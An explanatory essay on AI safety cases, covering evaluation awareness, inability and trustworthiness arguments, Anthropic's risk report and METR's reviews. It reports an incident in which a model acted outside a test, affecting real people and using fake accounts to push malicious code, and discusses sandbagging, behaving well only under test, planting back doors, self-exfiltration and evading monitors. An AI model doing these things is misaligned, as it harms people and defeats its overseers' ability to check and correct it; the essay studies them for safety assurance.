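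Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, and it never does. By the zero-failure rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful behaviour is below 1 in 1,000, as long as the model behaves the same way in use. But suppose the model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If the model recognises all of them, the results set no limit on the rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary use, however many scenarios of this kind the developer runs, because a model that misbehaves only outside tests would pass every one.

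A recent incident shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

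Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic, which develops Claude, and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. If it was training, the results support a claim about behaviour in use; otherwise, they show little except that the newer models are good at spotting tests.

A developer can remove suspected clues and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or build tests from recordings of real use. These checks are worth doing, but they have the same weakness as an ODD. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be responding to a clue that nobody thought to remove.

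### Arguing that the model can't do it

Much of the work on safety cases for general-purpose AI models builds on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. It describes four arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that outside measures would prevent one (control), that the model would behave well even though it could cause one (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference). Deference works only if someone has already shown that the advisers are trustworthy.

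Researchers at AISI turned the inability argument into a safety case template for cyberattack risk. The developer first describes how an attack might happen, for example with a novice using the model to break into a company's network. The developer then chooses proxy tasks that stand in for parts of the attack, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network, and decides how to run the tests, including which tools and how many attempts the model gets. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it couldn't help much with the real attack.

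An inability argument is strongest when the proxy task is much easier than the attack and is a necessary part of it. For example, a model that can't find a simple flaw surely can't find a difficult one. The developer also has to show that it tried hard to get the model to succeed, because a poor prompt or missing tool can make a capable model look incapable. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. So although inability arguments appeal mainly because they seem to require no evidence about the model's trustworthiness, they do require some.

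The argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm gets weaker as models improve. Once a model passes the easy tasks, the developer needs harder ones, which take longer to build and leave less margin between passing them and being able to cause the harm. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

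Safety cases sometimes have to rely on opinion instead of tests. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the model had saturated most of the tests of autonomy, meaning that it scored too well for them to measure its limits. The case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

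An inability argument also holds only for a limited time, which the developer can try to estimate. METR originally found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Suppose a harmful project would take an expert four weeks and the model can complete one-week tasks. Two doublings would close the gap, which would take 14 months at that rate, or seven months if progress were twice as fast. The estimate assumes that task length is a good measure of the danger, and a new tool could close the gap sooner. The developer should at least state in the safety case how large the margin is and when they will measure it again.

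### Arguing that people can trust the model

Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer may have to argue that it wouldn't. The most direct evidence is an alignment assessment, in which researchers give the model many chances to deceive, sabotage or seize control and record what it does. They can add an account of what training rewarded, studies of the model's internal workings, and records of how it behaves in real use.

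The developer also needs evidence that the assessment would detect a problem. One method is to deliberately train a model to misbehave, then ask investigators who haven't been told what is wrong with it to find the problem. This resembles testing the runway finder's monitor on approaches known to be misleading. It has a similar weakness, because misbehaviour that researchers train in may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by accident.

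This evidence also gets weaker as models become more capable. A more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests, and people find it harder to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Training can also teach a model to do well on the assessment without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has had this effect on their alignment benchmark results.

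As models improve, the inability argument fails, so developers have to rely on the trustworthiness argument just as the evidence for it becomes harder to believe.

### Back to established practice

Two papers from 2026 try to improve these cases. Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" but omit most of the traditional method, while Lee and colleagues think that method isn't enough for modern AI.

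Feakins and colleagues begin by noting that people justify safety cases by their success in industries such as nuclear power. That success supports using them for AI only if developers adopt those industries' practices. Engineers there start the case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. But much of the frontier AI literature concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, so the argument amounts to saying that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it.

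They also object to starting from a catastrophe threshold. If training has given a model a slightly wrong goal, it is unclear whether this becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars, or who decides. A safety engineer would record the wrong goal as a hazard straight away, then try to eliminate it, reduce the risk that remains, and ask a named person to accept whatever is left.

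Feakins and colleagues use the example of a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The knowledge comes partly from the training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because this is imperfect, add further safeguards. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as the model becoming too eager to please. Their proposed GSN diagram gives each hazard separate arguments about development, deployment and the period after deployment.

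This would be a clear improvement, mainly because it would make developers justify choices they made months before release, but it wouldn't solve the measurement problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle helps. But that principle compares the cost of a precaution with the risk, so it would justify any precaution if the risk is infinite, and it can't be applied if nobody can estimate the risk.

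### A common vocabulary

Lee and colleagues would change the contents of the argument. They complain that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's, so readers can't compare cases. Their taxonomy sorts the parts of a case as follows:

| Part | Types |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
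| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

The types can overlap. A template arranges them into a case. Four reusable patterns address recurring problems: abilities discovered during testing, tasks with no right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Lee and colleagues also propose connecting the case to live measurements, having an independent body validate it, and storing approved versions in a registry.

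The pattern for tasks with no right answer relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with what people already use. The case study is a government tool that helps evaluate tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). Experts often disagree about which bid is best, so the agency might argue that the tool disagrees with an expert panel no more often than a second panel would. This argument is reasonable if the experts are good, but if both panels favour large companies, a tool with the same bias can pass.

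Comparisons with an earlier model can also let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose a developer accepts each new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the one before. After ten releases, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰ (about 2.6) times what it was at the start. A developer using this pattern should keep at least one comparison with a fixed baseline.

The taxonomy would make cases easier to compare and gaps easier to see. It wouldn't strengthen weak evidence, and a team could fill in every part of the template without noticing that its model recognises the tests. The two proposals are compatible, since a developer could use Lee and colleagues' vocabulary within the lifelong process that Feakins and colleagues want.

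### Inside Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has come closer than most to publishing a real safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". The latest version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and runs to 186 pages. It covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

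The section on misalignment asks whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do poor work on safety research, plant a back door in code, or copy itself to outside computers. The argument has eight numbered claims, most of them about three kinds of misalignment:

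| Kind of misalignment | Risk before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

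Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover the important possibilities, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose. Claim 1 supports most of the others. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there isn't any if Claim 1 is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false.

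In part of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm would probably have to try many times, that many of these attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. Suppose monitors catch 10% of attempts. The chance that they miss all of 50 independent attempts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but the chance that they miss a single attempt is 90%. The argument therefore depends on how many attempts the harm requires, and Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately.

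The claims can also fail together, like the runway finder's protections in low sun. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards miss 1 in 10 severely misaligned models. If the two failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 1,000. But a model whose misalignment is still hidden has already got past the alignment assessment, so it may get past the monitors too. If safeguards miss half of such models, the chance of both failures rises to 1 in 200. Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is both unknown and widespread.

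Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident. It raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

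Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument. The review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it can't add much support to the claim that Claude is trustworthy, since a model that could hide misalignment from an assessment could presumably also hide it in a review.

### METR agrees, but not because of the argument

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld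 from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR accepted the conclusion largely because of an inability argument, while much of the case is about trustworthiness and safeguards. This matters for the next model because confidence based on limited capability shrinks with every improvement in capability. If Anthropic's alignment evidence had persuaded METR, some of the resulting confidence might carry over to a more capable model trained in a similar way.

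Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says none of its own conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. In a March 2026 review of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening the results of the alignment assessment.

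METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which again found that the catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said in August that they hadn't, though with less confidence than before.

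These reports fell short as safety cases even if every conclusion was true. They were still useful because Anthropic had written down its claims, so METR could say which ones it believed and why, and any reader can see how much depends on Claim 1.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the field is trying to verify claims too early. She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer a similar criticism by saying that building a proper safety case should include gathering evidence throughout development. Cotra is probably right that evidence is scarcer than argument at the moment. But an explicit argument still helps investigators decide what to look for, and it can counter confirmation bias if they try to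 refute each claim.

### Who requires a case?

Most of the demand for safety cases comes from AI companies' own policies. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. AISI started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, but British law doesn't require AI developers to write them.

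It is less clear what happens when a case falls short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value while the methods are this immature, since a rigid rule could force a company to stop because of a badly designed test. But it also lets the company that wrote the case decide what consequences to face if the case is weak.

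Some AI regulation includes similar requirements. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must give the EU's AI Office what is effectively a safety case, a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop being true. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't require a structured argument. Neither requires a regulator to approve a model before release, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.
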